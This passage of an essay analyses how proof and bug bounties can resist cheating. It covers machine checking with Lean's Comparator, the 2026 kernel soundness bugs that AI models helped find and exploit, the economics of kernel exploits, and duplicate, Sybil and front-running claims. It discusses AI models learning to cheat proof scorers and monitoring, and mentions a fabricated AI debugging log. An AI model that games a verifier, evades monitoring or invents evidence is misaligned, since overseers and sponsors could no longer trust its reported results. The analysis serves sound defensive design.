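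The sponsor can also require a working demonstration, such as a program that makes the software crash. This used to be a good filter because writing the demonstration was among the hardest parts of a report. Stenberg says that it now takes "a prompt or two". Somebody also has to run the demonstration to check that it works. One of the AI reports in his October slides included a log of a debugging session that never took place, for a crash that didn't happen. The requirement also excludes people who have noticed a real flaw but don't know how to exploit it.

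A sponsor can check a Lean proof automatically, but requiring one shuts out mathematicians who have a correct proof on paper and can't write Lean. AI systems can increasingly translate these proofs, and a sponsor can pay for translation separately, as Justin Sun's prize does. But the sponsor shouldn't offer to read paper proofs that have no Lean version, because someone would again have to review worthless submissions by hand, as Landau did.

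### What a false proof costs when a machine checks it

Machine checking lowers two costs in the model by Laszka and colleagues. The sponsor's cost of processing a submission falls to the price of computation. If a check takes ten minutes on a computer that rents for $3 an hour, a false proof costs the sponsor 50 cents, and 620 of them cost $310. The solver's cost of checking also falls, because anyone can run Comparator on the public challenge file. Honest solvers will usually discover their mistakes before submitting.

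Machine checking makes deposits much less of a burden. A solver whose proof has passed the sponsor's check can be almost certain of getting the deposit back if the sponsor is honest, so the deposit amounts to a short loan. It can also be small, since it only has to cover some computing. Invitations and reputation limits become mostly unnecessary, because rejecting a stranger's false proof takes no more work than rejecting an expert's.

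But the 50-cent cost is for a check that finishes in ten minutes. A solver can submit millions of lines of pointless lemmas, or a few lines that make Lean evaluate a function whose value would take longer than the age of the universe to compute. Such files only waste the sponsor's computer time, while files that try to deceive or take over the checker need other defences. At the same rental price, checking a thousand time-wasting files costs $72,000 if the sponsor lets each check run for 24 hours, but $500 if it stops each one after ten minutes.

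A strict limit could exclude genuine proofs, though, such as a huge Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis or Fermat's Last Theorem. Making solvers split long proofs into lemmas, as Proofgold does, is extra work for honest people. A sponsor could instead check every submission free for up to ten minutes and let solvers prepay for more time or a bigger machine, with a refund if the proof is valid. Most newcomers would then pay nothing. Someone with an enormous proof would pay perhaps tens of dollars, which is little compared with the cost of producing it. The sponsor would still need to limit each account's free checks, or a cheat could submit the same ten-minute file all day.

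### Complaints that no checker can settle

A solver whose proof fails the check may write to the sponsor and argue that the statement is wrong, that a definition isn't the standard one, or that the failure is the sponsor's fault. An AI system can produce such letters as easily as it produces bug reports, and they are long and technical enough to take hours to answer. The sponsor can't ignore them, because the statement may be wrong. Some letters will be correct but unimportant, like bug reports to curl about combinations of options that nobody uses. Others will seem pedantic but reveal an easy disproof that would win the prize.

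The sponsor can reduce this work by asking for evidence in Lean wherever possible, such as a counterexample or a trivial proof. The sponsor should also publish the complaints and answers, so that anyone with the same objection can find the reply. Stenberg wants the curl team to disclose every report it receives, including the invalid ones, after dealing with it.

Deposits work best for complaints that only a person can judge. If an expert needs an hour to decide whether a definition matches the literature, the complainant could deposit the price of that hour and get it back if the expert finds the complaint reasonable, even if mistaken. This is fairer to newcomers than refunding only correct complaints, because they are more likely to misunderstand a definition in good faith. An AI triage agent at $2 a complaint could group repeats and suggest answers, but if its error rate is anywhere near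 Elastic's 15 per cent disagreement, it shouldn't reject a complaint by itself when $10,000 depends on the answer.

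## Checking proofs from solvers who may cheat

Lean users normally take two blue check marks beside a theorem in the editor to mean that it is proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) includes a screenshot of those marks next to a short, nonsensical proof of the theorem. The proof exploits a fault outside the kernel, in one of Lean's functions for cutting up text. Every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 had the fault, which Ilunga's team found while trying out GPT-5.6 on code review. A sponsor who accepted a screenshot or a log from the solver's own computer as evidence could have paid for this proof.

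The Lean manual describes four levels of checking. The lowest is the check marks, which protect against honest mistakes. A more cautious user can list the axioms a theorem depends on, or run lean4checker, which rechecks the compiled proofs with the kernel. For proof marketplaces, competitions with large prizes and AI systems that may be misaligned, the manual recommends Comparator together with independent kernels, which are Lean proof checkers written by other people.

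### What each step stops

| Step | Attack it stops |
|---|---|
| Build the submission in a sandbox | Code that damages the sponsor's computer or edits the challenge file |
| Export the result as plain data | Forged compiled files that attack the program reading them |
| Compare it with the challenge file | A proof of an easier theorem, or a changed definition |
| Check the axioms | Hidden uses of `sorry` and invented axioms |
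| Replay it through Lean's kernel | Invalid proofs, including ones that hostile code added without any check |
| Replay it through independent kernels | Proofs that exploit a bug in Lean's own kernel |

In the sandbox of Lean's Comparator, a submission can read the whole disk but write almost nowhere outside the project's build folder. The sponsor should therefore keep other solvers' unpaid proofs on a different machine, or a hostile submission could read one during the build and use it. The sandbox program has also had a weakness, and Comparator's instructions include an extra setting to guard against it on Linux versions before 7.1.

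Building a Lean file produces a compiled file, which Lean normally loads straight into memory without checking its format. An attacker can forge such a file to corrupt whatever program opens it. Comparator runs an exporter in another sandbox to write out every definition and proof as text, and never loads the solver's compiled files itself. All later steps use the text, which contains no code that could run.

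SafeVerify, which Vadim Fomin adopted for TheoremMarketplace, compares the sponsor's compiled file with the solver's. Like Comparator, it checks that the theorem is the same and allows only the three standard axioms. But somebody has to compile the submission safely beforehand, and the tool has to open a file that may be forged. In *Lean Kernel Arena* (Breitner, 2026), a forum discussion, Jason Rute mentions that James Hanson had recently found tricks that worked against SafeVerify but not Comparator. Rute adds that lean4checker doesn't check axioms at all and won't detect whether the solver has removed the theorem. SafeVerify may be good enough for a contest with play money, but a sponsor offering real money should use Comparator.

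Comparator also compares some basic definitions that the kernel treats specially. It would have caught the redefinition of `False` on Proof Market. If the sponsor leaves an answer for the solver to fill in, Comparator can check that the answer has the right type, but a person still has to judge it.

The three permitted axioms state that equivalent propositions are equal, that related elements become equal in a quotient (a standard way of building new types), and that one can choose an element from any nonempty type. Mathematicians use all three routinely, but allowing only these axioms excludes some proofs from honest solvers. Lean can do a long calculation quickly by running compiled code, but since version 4.29 it has recorded each such result as a new axiom. Independent kernels can't confirm these results because they don't have Lean's compiler. A sponsor should tell solvers about this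 restriction before they start, since avoiding compiled code can make some proofs much slower to check.

Recent versions of Comparator can also start from exported files. A sponsor could therefore ask solvers to send the export along with the source, then check the export without running the solvers' code. This would make the sandbox unnecessary, though the files can be very large.

### The kernel bugs of 2026

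Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recalls that for many years people found very few soundness bugs in Lean's kernel, but in 2026 AI models became very good at finding them. Other proof assistants had the same trouble. In March, people working with Claude found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

The most public failure concerned the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof", written with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and it passed both Lean's kernel and nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small proof of `False` and reported the bug, and Lean's developers had a fix within an hour.

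de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the proof relied on two unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of data type. Nanoda did check that part, but accepted it because of a mistake of its own. Bailey's program had received a fix for that mistake a week before the report about Lean, but Kumar's proof had passed a slightly older version. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the bug in Lean's kernel worked even through Comparator.

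Developers found and fixed several more bugs in the following weeks. The table is based on the release notes for that version and three others: the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) and *Lean 4.33.1* (2026).

| Fix released | Fault in Lean | What still stopped a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A bug that only code running alongside the kernel could exploit | Comparator |
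| 28 July | The unchecked part in the Collatz proof | An up-to-date nanoda |
| 10 August | Some types that could turn out to be propositions went unrecognized | An independent kernel such as nanoda |
| 21 August | A store of earlier comparisons that could change later results | nanoda |
| 21 August | A faulty test for whether something is a proposition | Probably lean4lean, but not nanoda |
| 21 August | Memory corruption on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory | nanoda |

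AI systems helped find at least three of these bugs. Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find the bug that Lean's developers fixed on 22 July. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the bug in the store of comparisons after using the company's internal models, and an OpenAI agent then produced two different exploits for it.

Comparator with a current copy of nanoda would have stopped five of the six known bugs. But the count doesn't show how many bugs remain, and most of the people who found these six were only trying to break Lean's own kernel.

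### Why a second kernel does not multiply the safety

Suppose each of two kernels has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting an honest solver's mistaken proof. If the kernels fail independently, the chance that both accept it is one in a million. This is a good reason to run a second kernel as a safeguard against honest mistakes.

An attacker deliberately looks for a bug in each kernel, then writes a proof that uses both, as the Collatz proof did. This works only if each kernel contains a bug that the attacker can find. If the chance of that is 50 per cent for each kernel, both have one in 25 per cent of cases. The second kernel therefore halves the risk, whereas the calculation for accidental errors gave a thousandfold reduction. The attacker's costs also add up instead of multiplying, so if each bug takes $20,000 of computing and expert time to find, defeating two kernels costs about $40,000.

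Cheating is easier if both kernels have the same bug. In the case of the faulty test for propositions, Nanoda accepted the same false proof as Lean's kernel, although Bailey had written Nanoda independently. Lean4lean, Mario Carneiro's kernel, had the Collatz bug because its code for those data types follows the official kernel closely. Shared bugs are hard to avoid. In the forum discussion, Breitner remarked that people writing new checkers have little to go on besides the official kernel's behaviour, so they can copy its mistakes without knowing it.

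Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, goes further in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), published five days after the Collatz proof. Paulson writes that they know of no case where an independent checker caught a soundness error that had passed a proof assistant's own kernel. They compare a second checker to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case the first breaks down, only to find that it won't start either. The August release notes provide a counterexample, since nanoda rejected both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

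Storing complete proofs helps when the solver is untrusted, because the sponsor can check a stored proof without running the solver's code. Paulson considers this storage unnecessary, since a proof assistant can protect its kernel from the rest of the program in other ways. That may be true for colleagues who share a machine.

Using more kernels makes cheating harder if their developers work differently. By December, people had entered 36 checkers in the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them on valid and invalid proofs. If five independent kernels each had a 50 per cent chance of containing a usable bug, all five would have one about 3 per cent of the time. The true figure is higher because kernels share some bugs. But an attacker needs every bug to be unfixed on the day of the check, so fixing one can stop the attack.

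### A million-dollar prize for False

A solver who finds a soundness bug can use one proof of `False` to claim every open bounty, so the bug is worth the total of those bounties. A sponsor with 200 open bounties of $5,000 each is in effect offering a million dollars for a proof of `False`.

Suppose again that it costs $40,000 to defeat two kernels. Nobody would spend that to steal one $5,000 bounty. But the same exploit would work on every open bounty, so a thief would break even with eight and make $960,000 with 200 if every claim were paid. A sponsor who opens more bounties therefore increases the incentive to cheat, even if each bounty stays at $5,000.

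A sponsor can limit what it loses in a single raid by capping the total prize money on offer at once. A $40,000 cap would keep a thief who claims every prize from making a profit only if finding a kernel bug costs at least that much. Nobody knows what it costs, and the cost is probably falling as AI models improve. The same bug may also work on other sponsors who use Lean, some of whom offer much larger prizes, so a thief could still profit from it despite one sponsor's cap.

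In Fomin's forum discussion, Bolton Bailey suggested that the sponsor wait a week or so before each payment. If anyone proves `False` in the meantime, a group of trusted people takes control of the money. A week would have been enough for the Collatz proof, which took three days to explain. The delay costs honest solvers little, since a week's interest on $5,000 is about $10 at 10 per cent a year. At the end of the week, the sponsor should check the proof again with the newest version of every kernel, in case somebody has fixed a relevant bug.

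The trouble is that somebody has to look at the proof. Many people examined a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but an obscure lemma may get no readers at all in its week. A thief who claims 200 bounties on the same day will attract attention, so a patient one would claim them one at a time, and choose theorems that are probably true. If d is the chance that somebody exposes a false proof during the delay, and the first exposure ends the scheme, the thief can expect to collect about

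$5,000 × (1 − d) / d

This comes to $20,000 if d is 20 per cent, and $95,000 if it is 5 per cent. A thief who has spent $40,000 breaks even when d is about 11 per cent. A cap doesn't help much if the sponsor replaces each claimed bounty with a new one. Paying someone to inspect a few randomly chosen winning proofs would be better, because even a modest chance of discovery makes cheating unprofitable.

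A standing reward for a proof of `False` gives anyone who finds a bug a legal way to sell it. To work, the reward must exceed what the finder could expect to gain by cheating. That is $20,000 if the chance of being caught is 20 per cent, and $95,000 if it is 5 per cent, so a sponsor who inspects proofs carefully can offer a smaller reward. If the reward exceeds the $40,000 it costs to find the bugs, people will look for them just to collect it. One sponsor would then be paying for the security of everyone who uses Lean, which is a good argument for several sponsors to share the cost.

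The reward should cover any way of getting the sponsor's whole system to accept `False`, including faults in the sandbox or in Comparator. The sponsor also needs to say publicly which part failed. Kim Morrison worried in Fomin's discussion that if a home-made checker built on Lean accepted `False`, people would conclude that Lean itself had accepted it.

These measures make the bug less profitable to exploit and more profitable to report, though none of them removes it. They are cheap enough that a sponsor with many open bounties should use all of them.

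### Simpler checkers and verified ones

Carneiro advised Fomin not to use Lean and to choose a checker whose main advantage is simplicity, suggesting Metamath, HOL Light or Carneiro's own Metamath Zero, which is designed for provable correctness. A short program has fewer places for a bug and is easier to verify. But Fomin wanted to stay with Lean because mathematicians already used it. Most sponsors now have the same reason to stay with Lean, since solvers and AI provers write in it. Before a solver could state a modern theorem in another system, someone would also have to translate much of Mathlib, which has about 2.5 million lines.

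A verified kernel offers much of the same protection without leaving Lean. It comes with a machine-checked proof that the kernel never accepts a proof of something false. Carneiro has worked on such a proof for lean4lean for years. In August 2026 the proof didn't yet cover the data types involved in the Collatz bug, and de Moura writes that completing that part would have exposed the bug. By October, he expected the work to take only a few more months. In early December, Breitner mentioned rumours that an AI system had finished the underlying theory, but nobody had published it.

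On 30 July, five days after the Collatz proof appeared, Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean at the Lean FRO, asked Claude to write a different kind of checker, one that would justify each of its steps in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It could handle a large part of Mathlib, but the extra work made it too slow, and Breitner abandoned it. The attempt produced a useful tool that rebuilds Lean's complicated data types from simpler ones and that also caught both of the OpenAI agent's exploits.

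Breitner then supervised Claude in writing con-leche, a kernel in Lean. Its correctness theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory. Since `False` has no such interpretation, con-leche can't accept a proof of it unless set theory is inconsistent. The theorem covers mistakes in the kernel's program as well as possible flaws in Lean's logic.

The guarantee isn't absolute. Lean's official kernel checked Claude's correctness proof, so a bug in that kernel could undermine the guarantee, but only if the proof happens to depend on the bug. A more practical concern is that Lean's compiler could translate con-leche incorrectly, or that the software supporting con-leche while it runs could have a fault. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust, as con-ron, and used a verification tool to prove that con-ron follows the same checking algorithm.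 A false proof would now probably need matching faults in the Lean and Rust compilers or their supporting software to pass both checkers.

Con-leche is fast as well as verified. De Moura reports that it checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds with eight parallel threads, and executes fewer instructions than the official kernel. Lean 4.35 added a single command that runs a development through the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. At this speed, a sponsor has no reason to leave one out to save money, at least for proofs of ordinary size. Very large proofs are harder to check. One existing project has more than 50 million lines of Lean, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion, which the present method of exporting and rechecking everything can't handle.

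### A bet on an undetected false proof

In September 2026, two people who work with formal methods bet $256 on whether a false Lean proof would fool experts. The one who bet yes wins if, within a year, somebody publishes a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator, and the flaw takes at least 48 hours to be discovered. At least two experienced Lean programmers must also have spent time examining and discussing the proof. The flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle mistake in the statement. The winner chooses a charity to receive the money.

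The bettor who says yes has a background in security and formal methods, and expects AI companies to train their models heavily on Lean because a computer can score the results. Models trained this way tend to find ways to cheat the scorer. A model that has learned to defeat both Lean's kernel and the company's monitoring could probably also fool many humans. The bettor is also unsure whether OpenAI's models found the kernel bugs because someone asked them to or while trying to cheat during training.

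The other bettor, who reviews Lean programs at the Mathlib Initiative, agrees that more soundness bugs will turn up and that AI systems will exploit them. The two bettors disagree about how long an exploit could stay hidden. Lean users can inspect a suspicious proof in many ways, and an exploit that gets past the kernel usually looks odd in at least one of them. For example, the faulty declaration in the Collatz proof causes an error when someone writes it as ordinary Lean code. The commands needed for such tricks are also distinctive enough to search for. A kernel exploit must also appear in the exported file, which experts can study safely for as long as they like.

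The 2026 record supports the bettor who says no, at least about kernel bugs. The bettor who says yes concedes that everybody who reviewed the Collatz proof, including Claude, could see the cheating. Breitner has not seen any AI agent try to exploit Lean without being told to, only publicity stunts that made it look that way. But the bet also covers mistakes in the statement, and the audits of the *Annals of Mathematics* statements showed that those are much more common. The bettor who says no admits to having thought less about such mistakes, and also worries about a small exploit inside an enormous proof.

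A sponsor could lose money even if experts are as quick as the second bettor hopes, because the bet is about proofs that at least two experienced people examine. Most $5,000 lemmas won't get that much attention unless the sponsor pays for it.

### How the Riemann hypothesis proof was certified

Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was too long for anyone to search by hand for a hidden exploit. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in a day by answering four questions that Kevin Buzzard had published on Xena the week before. The questions were whether the formal statement is the right one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof is valid.

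The statement was the easiest part, because Mathlib already contained a definition of the hypothesis that experts in number theory and Lean had examined. Members of the community wrote a separate challenge file that contained only this statement and imported only Mathlib. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also confirmed that the copies of Mathlib and its dependencies were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which ruled out a changed definition inside the library.

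Sutherland compiled all 175,187 modules of the proof without an error. Its five main theorems depended only on the three standard axioms. Dozens of other people also compiled the code and obtained the same exported file of about 62 gigabytes. Their agreement makes it very unlikely that a problem on one person's computer affected the result.

Comparator compared the theorem with the challenge file, and a new mode of con-leche did the same with different code. The Lean manual lists a possible bug in Comparator among the risks that remain after its strictest check, and a second implementation reduces that risk.

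Lean's kernel then checked every compiled module, finishing by about 18:17 UTC on 20 November. Nanoda accepted the full export at 19:05 and con-leche at 21:19, and lean4lean finished checking the compiled modules at about 21:55. Lean's kernel was still checking the export, because it can use only one processor thread. The certificate that the communities published the next afternoon listed the official kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several third-party checkers.

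Some of the first runs failed. Lean4lean stopped on five modules because they exceeded its default step limit, and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36 neither accepted nor rejected the proof because they didn't support one of its data types, so Sutherland used a newer con-leche. The bundled lean4lean couldn't read files from the older Lean version that Alpöge had used.

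A sponsor who required every bundled kernel to accept a proof would therefore have rejected a correct proof of the Riemann hypothesis on the first day. The rules need to distinguish a kernel that finds an error from one that runs out of time or can't read the file. An error should stop the payment until someone has explained it. In the other cases, the sponsor can raise the time limit or use a newer version of the kernel. The rules should also specify how many kernels must accept the proof in the end.

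Much of this procedure would work for an ordinary bounty. Con-leche could check one of the longest proofs in existence within minutes, so a short proof takes very little computing time. The checks left little doubt that the theorem was proved, whatever the Clay Mathematics Institute decides about its own prize for the hypothesis. A sponsor with a new lemma can run the same programs, but won't have dozens of volunteers eager to find something wrong.

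## Duplicate claims, copying and shared credit

In a contest on the audit platform Code4rena, the judges paid for 15 reports of medium- or high-severity flaws in the code of a project called Numoen. The award table in Code4rena's *Historical info* shows that these reports described only seven different flaws, so eight were duplicates. Five reviewers reported one of the flaws.

Duplicates are common in audit competitions because everyone reads the same new code in the same few weeks. AI tools are now making them common elsewhere. Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel, says the kernel's security list went from two or three reports a week about two years earlier to five to ten a day in early 2026 (quoted in Willison, 2026). Most of these were correct, but every day two people would report the same bug, which Tarreau says had never happened before. In May, Linux's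 creator, Linus Torvalds, complained of "enormous duplication" by people who run the same tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026).

Less is known about duplicates in commercial bug bounties. HackerOne reported in November that its AI agents process nearly half of all submissions, mainly clear duplicates, spam and reports of things that aren't vulnerabilities, but it gave no separate figure for duplicates. Programs that cover open-source code get more duplicates because several researchers scan the same files.

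Proof bounties will probably have the same problem. If five companies run similar provers on a new list of theorems, valid proofs of the easy ones could arrive within hours of each other. Code4rena used to reduce this overlap with a "bot race" in the first hour of each audit. It gave the best automated report to all the reviewers and stopped paying for anything in it. A sponsor could likewise run a good prover on the list first and offer bounties only on the theorems that remained unproved. At Aleph's average of $74 per problem, this would cost $7,400 for a hundred theorems of competition difficulty.

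### What hunters dislike about duplicates

A hunter whose report turns out to be a duplicate has usually done the same work as the winner. Pearson and Russchen, in *Cut the Noise, Keep the Signal*, say that slow responses and missed recognition frustrate hunters. Both work for HackerOne, which sells a tool for detecting duplicates. A duplicate can also delay the hunter's next report. HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague (2026), explains in *AI Won't Make Bug Bounty Hunters Obsolete. It Makes Them Indispensable* that the company now gives priority to people with a record of valid, non-duplicate findings, so everybody else waits longer. Shubham Shah, a security researcher and experienced hunter, also told Help Net Security that organizations now take much longer to review legitimate reports, and that the joy of reporting to bug bounties "is quickly dissipating".

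The earlier report is often confidential, so the hunter has to take the company's word that it exists. A sponsor of proofs can do better by publishing the arrival time and fingerprint of every submission. A fingerprint is a short string that a program computes from a file, and it doesn't reveal the file, but any change to the file changes the string. Once the sponsor publishes the winning proof, the losers can compute its fingerprint and confirm that it was listed before theirs.

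Identifying duplicates is also easier for proofs, because any two accepted proofs of the same posted theorem are duplicates, however different they look. Code4rena's judges, by contrast, must decide whether two reports describe the same functional vulnerability, and they can award 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the credit to a report that misses the worst consequence.

### Dividing a reward among several finders

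Bug bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw, whereas audit competitions divide the credit. Code4rena gives each of n finders

w × d^(n−1) / n

points, where w is the value of the flaw and d is a number below 1. Dividing by n shares the credit equally, and the other factor reduces the total as more people find the same flaw. According to Code4rena's *Awarding*, w is 10 for a high-severity flaw and 3 for a medium one, and d is now 0.85. The report that the judges select for publication earns a bonus of 30 per cent. Older audits, including Numoen's, used d = 0.9. Cantina's *Prize-pot Distribution* gives figures that match the older constant, and HackenProof's *ca bounty distribution rules* state it outright.

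The table compares the rules for a flaw worth 10 points, without the bonus.

| Finders | First takes all | Equal split | d = 0.9 | d = 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 each | 10 each | 10 each |
| 2 | 10 to the first | 5 each | 4.5 each | 4.25 each |
| 3 | 10 to the first | 3.33 each | 2.7 each | 2.41 each |
| 5 | 10 to the first | 2 each | 1.31 each | 1.04 each |

The platform then divides the pot in proportion to points. In the Numoen audit, the only person to find one medium flaw received about $5,285, while most of the five people who found another medium flaw got $533 each. This gives reviewers a strong reason to look where others don't.

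When the prize is for a single theorem, solvers have no other theorem to switch to, so the penalty only makes the prize less attractive. In the earlier model, 16 solvers each spend $500 for a 10 per cent chance of proving a $10,000 theorem. If the sponsor waits for a deadline and divides the prize equally among everyone with a proof, each solver still wins $509 on average, with less risk. If the sponsor applies the penalty with d = 0.9 and keeps the difference, each of the 16 would win only $463 on average, less than the $500 cost. Only 14 solvers would therefore enter, and the chance of a proof would fall from 81 to 77 per cent.

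### One solver with several accounts

Code4rena introduced the penalty partly to discourage Sybil identities, which are several accounts that one person runs to collect a larger share. *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*, by the pseudonymous security researcher Drastic Watermelon (2025), shows that the penalty often fails.

If w = 10 and d = 0.9, and we ignore the effect on the value of a point, a reviewer who alone finds a flaw gets 10 points. Reporting it from two accounts earns 4.5 points twice, or only 9 in total. But if one rival has also found the flaw, an honest reviewer gets 4.5 points, while a reviewer who reports it from two accounts gets 5.4, because there are then three reports worth 2.7 points each. The rival's reward falls from 4.5 points to 2.7.

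In general, if there are m rivals, opening a second account multiplies the cheat's points by

2 × d × (m + 1) / (m + 2)

With d = 0.9 this is 0.9 for no rivals, 1.2 for one and 1.35 for two. Code4rena's present constant lowers the gain from a second account to 13 per cent when there is one rival. Deterring a second account would require d to be 0.75 or less with one rival, and 0.5 or less for any number of rivals. At 0.5, two honest people who found the same flaw would get only 2.5 points each.

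The cheat has to guess whether there is a rival. If there is at most one, a second account raises the cheat's expected reward when the chance of a rival is above 53 per cent with d = 0.9, or 73 per cent with d = 0.85. Some contests remove the guesswork by judging reports before the deadline. A reviewer who learns that a flaw already has three reports, including their own, can send two more and raise their points from 2.7 to 3.94.

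Drastic Watermelon nevertheless expects practical obstacles to prevent large-scale cheating. Code4rena's *Judging criteria* treat several reports from one account as a single report, so a cheat needs separate accounts, sometimes with separate identity documents and tax details. The reports also have to arrive at different times and look as if different people wrote them. HackerOne now requires identity checks before anyone can submit to a paid program. But these checks also exclude some honest people, and a cheat can get around them by recruiting a friend.

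A copied proof is easier to disguise than a copied bug report, because an AI system can rename the lemmas and rearrange the argument, and the kernel will still accept the result. A sponsor who pays only for the first valid proof does not need to detect copies, because a second account that submits one earns nothing. For a single theorem, this is a better reason to choose the first-proof rule than its simplicity.

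Sponsors sometimes want more than one proof. Lim, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Collaborative Formalization of Mathematics and Programs*, give the example of a theorem that a list can be sorted. In Rocq, a proof can contain a working sorting program, and some proofs give faster programs than others. They suggest paying half the reward for the second proof, a quarter for the third and so on, which keeps the total below twice the reward. But one solver could submit a proof, resubmit it with superficial changes, and collect one and a half times the reward. It would be safer to post a separate bounty for what the sponsor wants, such as a sorting program with a proven limit on its running time.

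### Copying a claim in transit

Paying the first claimant makes it profitable to steal a claim. On the day TheoremMarketplace opened, Bolton Bailey asked in Fomin's forum discussion whether whoever orders the transactions could replace a solver's account with their own, which is called front-running. A submission to a blockchain usually waits in public view before it is recorded. A copier can take the proof, substitute another payment address and offer a higher fee to have the copy processed first. The kernel accepts the copy because it is the same proof. If solvers send proofs to an ordinary inbox instead, an employee of the sponsor could copy one and claim the prize.

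The usual remedy is commit and reveal:

1. The solver puts the proof, a payment address and a long random number into one file and computes its fingerprint.
2. The solver publishes the fingerprint and waits until nobody can alter the record.
3. The solver publishes the file.
4. Anyone can check that the file matches the fingerprint. If the kernel accepts the proof, the earliest matching fingerprint wins.

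A copier who first sees the proof in step 3 is too late. The payment address is in the file so that nobody can republish the fingerprint and later claim the proof as their own. The random number matters when the solution is short. Without it, a rival could discover a three-digit answer by computing the fingerprint of every possibility and seeing which one matched.

Proofgold uses this method and won't accept a document until the network has confirmed the commitment. But the solver has to publish a long proof in pieces, and a rival who reads the first few might finish it faster. The solver should therefore commit to every piece before revealing any of them.

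A sponsor doesn't need a blockchain for this, because a solver can post a fingerprint of the proof on any public site that records the time reliably. Adam Kurkiewicz pointed out in Fomin's discussion that a fingerprint is as good as an encrypted copy of the proof and cheaper to store.

### Waiting until a rival appears

Commit and reveal protects a solver from copiers who don't have a solution, but not from someone who already has one and is withholding it. *Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) analyses this case for a bug bounty on smart contracts. The proposed system runs several independently written versions of a program side by side. If the versions disagree, the contract stops and pays a bounty to whoever caused the disagreement. An attacker can steal the contract's money only with an input that makes every version fail in the same way.

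An attacker who finds a bug in one version can report it and earn the bounty B, or keep quiet and look for a way to break all the versions. Breaking them all could earn the whole balance X, but somebody else may report a bug first. If q is the chance of breaking everything in time, keeping quiet is worth q × X on average. In data from an old NASA experiment, inputs that broke at least one of three versions were about 4,400 times as common as inputs that broke all three. For an attacker who works as fast as all the honest hunters together, q is about 1 in 4,401, so a bounty of $228 is enough to protect $1 million.

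Front-running ruins this calculation. An attacker who can always get ahead of an honest hunter keeps the bounty as insurance, and waiting is worth

q × X + (1 − q) × B

This exceeds B whenever X does. The sponsor would then have to offer over $1 million to protect $1 million. Commit and reveal doesn't help, because an attacker who sees a rival's commitment appear can post one first without knowing what the rival's contains.

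Breidenbach and colleagues therefore hide the commitment itself. The hunter computes a new payment address from the bounty contract's address, the hunter's own address and a secret key, then sends a deposit there. To everyone else it looks like an ordinary payment to a new address. When the hunter reveals the key, the contract recomputes the address, confirms that the deposit arrived and collects it. To be sure of getting in first, an attacker has to keep making commitments, each with its own deposit. For a $100,000 bounty, a week of waiting and 25 minutes to reveal, the researchers calculate that a deposit of $278 makes this unprofitable. A cautious sponsor could ask for more, since a larger deposit would still be small compared with the bounty.

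The same arrangement would suit Lean's kernels. A sponsor could pay for any file that one kernel accepts and another correctly rejects. Someone who finds a bug in one kernel would then have a reason to report it before finding a matching bug in the others.

Solvers can also withhold the proof of an ordinary theorem if the prize rises over time. A solver could finish the proof on the first day, publish its fingerprint and wait for the prize to grow. If a rival then revealed a proof, the solver could reveal the older one and still win. To prevent this, commitments should expire after a day or so, and anyone who renews one should lose the earlier date. Solvers should also avoid announcing which theorem a fingerprint is for, because the fingerprint alone, posted on a public site, proves the date just as well and doesn't warn a rival who is also waiting for the prize to grow.

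### Certificates tied to a payment key

Bailey proposed a method that makes copying useless and doesn't need a separate commitment. The solver runs the Lean checker on their own computer and produces a short cryptographic certificate, called a zk-SNARK, which shows that the check succeeded without revealing the proof. The calculation includes the solver's public key, which identifies where the money should go. A thief would have to make a new certificate to substitute another key, and that requires knowing a proof.

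Producing the certificate takes much more computing than the original check, because the solver has to account cryptographically for every step the checker executed. Verifying it can be cheap. Bailey described a common trick in which a second certificate proves that the first is valid, and estimated in November 2024 that verification on Ethereum would cost about $18. Kurkiewicz objected that people who offer prizes for theorems usually want to read the proof. The solver would still have to provide it later, so the process would again have two stages.

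Such a certificate could trigger the automatic payment that Alexander Hicks suggested. But the certificate only shows that a particular checker accepted the proof. If that checker has a soundness bug, the certificate hides the evidence that would help others find it. A sponsor with a decent reputation should prefer commit and reveal, which leaves everyone with a proof they can inspect.

### Proofs that were already in the literature

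In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that catalogues the problems, replied that GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved them, and Weil deleted the announcement. The site's label "open" meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution.

Eleven months before the searches, Kurkiewicz had suggested offering bounties on all the unsolved Erdős problems, and put the total of Erdős's own offers at $33,817. A sponsor who had followed this advice and relied on the site's labels could have paid for solutions that had been in libraries for years. An AI system may also reproduce an argument from a paper in its training data without mentioning the paper.

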